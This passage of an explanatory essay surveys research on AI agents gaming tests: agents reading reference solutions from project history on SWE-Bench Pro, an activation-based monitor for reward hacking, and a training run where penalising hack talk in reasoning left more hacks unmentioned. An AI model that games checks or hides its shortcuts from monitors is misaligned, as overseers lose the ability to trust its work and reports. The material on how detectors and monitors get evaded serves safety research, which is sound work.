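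This gives a rate of exploitation without a judge having to interpret each program, but it doesn't identify the motive. A model might be trying to help because it thinks the test is a later and more accurate statement of what the user wants. A model that fails an impossible task may have the right goal, may not have found a way to cheat, or may have recognised the contradiction as a trap.

Luo and colleagues, at Scale AI, looked for similar behaviour in ordinary tests. They examined 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a task on one of five benchmarks. Language models judged each run, and a second judge challenged the first. The judges recorded a violation only if evidence showed how the agent had got round the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this had affected its grade or was meant to. A common shortcut was to read the reference solution in the project's history, which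 stores earlier versions of the code.

The table shows results from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. A task counts as a violation if any successful attempt on it was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
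| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A model that stops cheating on a task may start to fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. This explains only a little of the fall between the two Fable models. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24, or 67%. But the models didn't all run under the same conditions, and Luo and colleagues treat the rates as descriptions of these runs, not fixed properties of the models.

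The zero for GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, but a model with a true violation rate of 1% would still have about a 38% chance of showing none in 96 tasks. If a model took a shortcut but left no sign that it knew what it was doing, the judges could call its pass unearned but usually not a violation. A low rate also doesn't show which goal the model has. Its goal may be to do the task as intended, or it may have learned that reading old solutions gets punished. Beigi and colleagues' coding model, for example, moved to whichever loophole remained open.

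The judges are fallible too. Two of the researchers classified 39 runs themselves and agreed on 31, and the automatic verdicts matched theirs on all 31. The researchers disagreed on the other eight, about a fifth of the sample, even though they had designed the categories.

Conflict cases about happiness would be harder to build. Developers could let a shop robot choose between a contented customer who never smiles and a miserable one who smiles constantly, and see whom it tries to help. But they can't safely give it a device that freezes people's faces into smiles. They would have to simulate dangerous options like this, and the robot might notice that they aren't real.

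### Reading the network's activity

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might catch a shortcut that doesn't show in the answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for small models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They trained a "hack" version of each model on examples of gaming a scoring rule and a "control" version on ordinary instructions.

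The monitor first breaks the activity in the model's last four layers into simpler features. For each word or part of a word the model produces, a classifier then estimates the probability that the activity comes from the hack version. The monitor flags the answer if the average probability across it is at least 0.5.

To test the monitor on models it hadn't seen, the researchers trained more versions on mixtures of hack examples and ordinary ones. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were actually hacks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags, with 1 being a perfect score.

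| Hack examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor would score 0.76 if, for instance, 24% of its alarms were false and it missed 24% of the hacks. Such a monitor could be useful as an early warning, but it is too unreliable to clear a model of suspicion.

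When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest near the beginning for Llama and near the end for Qwen. For some models trained on only 5% or 10% hack examples, the signal was stronger when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. The control versions showed no such effect.

It is even less clear what the monitor has learned to detect. Its training labels recorded which version of the model produced the activity, not whether an answer was a hack. An honest answer from the version trained on hacks therefore counted as a hack, and the monitor may respond partly to tone or another difference between the versions. The monitor's agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it detects more than such differences, but GPT-4o's judgement is itself an indicator. An AI that developed an indicator goal in ordinary training might also lack the patterns that this training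 on hacks produced.

### When the detector becomes a target

All these detectors work best on an AI that nobody has trained to pass them. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

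The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

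If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even as hacking increased. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

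Training made reasoning with fewer suspicious words more likely, just as training on smiles makes smiles more likely. This could have happened without the model intending to hide anything.

Probes could fail in the same way. Roger and colleagues hope that developers will eventually use detectors to train AI systems not to tamper, but they tested theirs on fixed examples, not against an AI trying to evade them. If a probe misses 4% of fake positives, an AI that tampers in a way the probe misses will keep its full reward. Training will then favour those kinds of tampering, and the miss rate may rise above 4%. Roger and colleagues recommend testing detectors against agents that have an incentive to evade them.

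Developers can keep a detector out of training and use it only to check the finished system, but a weaker form of the problem remains. Suppose the detector misses 20% of AIs with indicator goals, and every training run produces such an AI. If the developers start again whenever the detector flags one, and the misses are independent, the chance that an AI will pass is 67% within five attempts (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% within ten.

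A fresh test can reduce this risk. After Luo and colleagues repaired a faulty benchmark task, they replayed the old exploit and also ran new attempts, judging those by the original standard. They ran the new attempts because a patch could block the recorded route to a solution while leaving another route open. For goals, the equivalent would be a second detector that had played no part in choosing the AI. Researchers would still have to measure its miss rate on AIs whose goals they already knew, and at present those are mostly models like the ones in AuditBench, in which researchers implanted the behaviours themselves.
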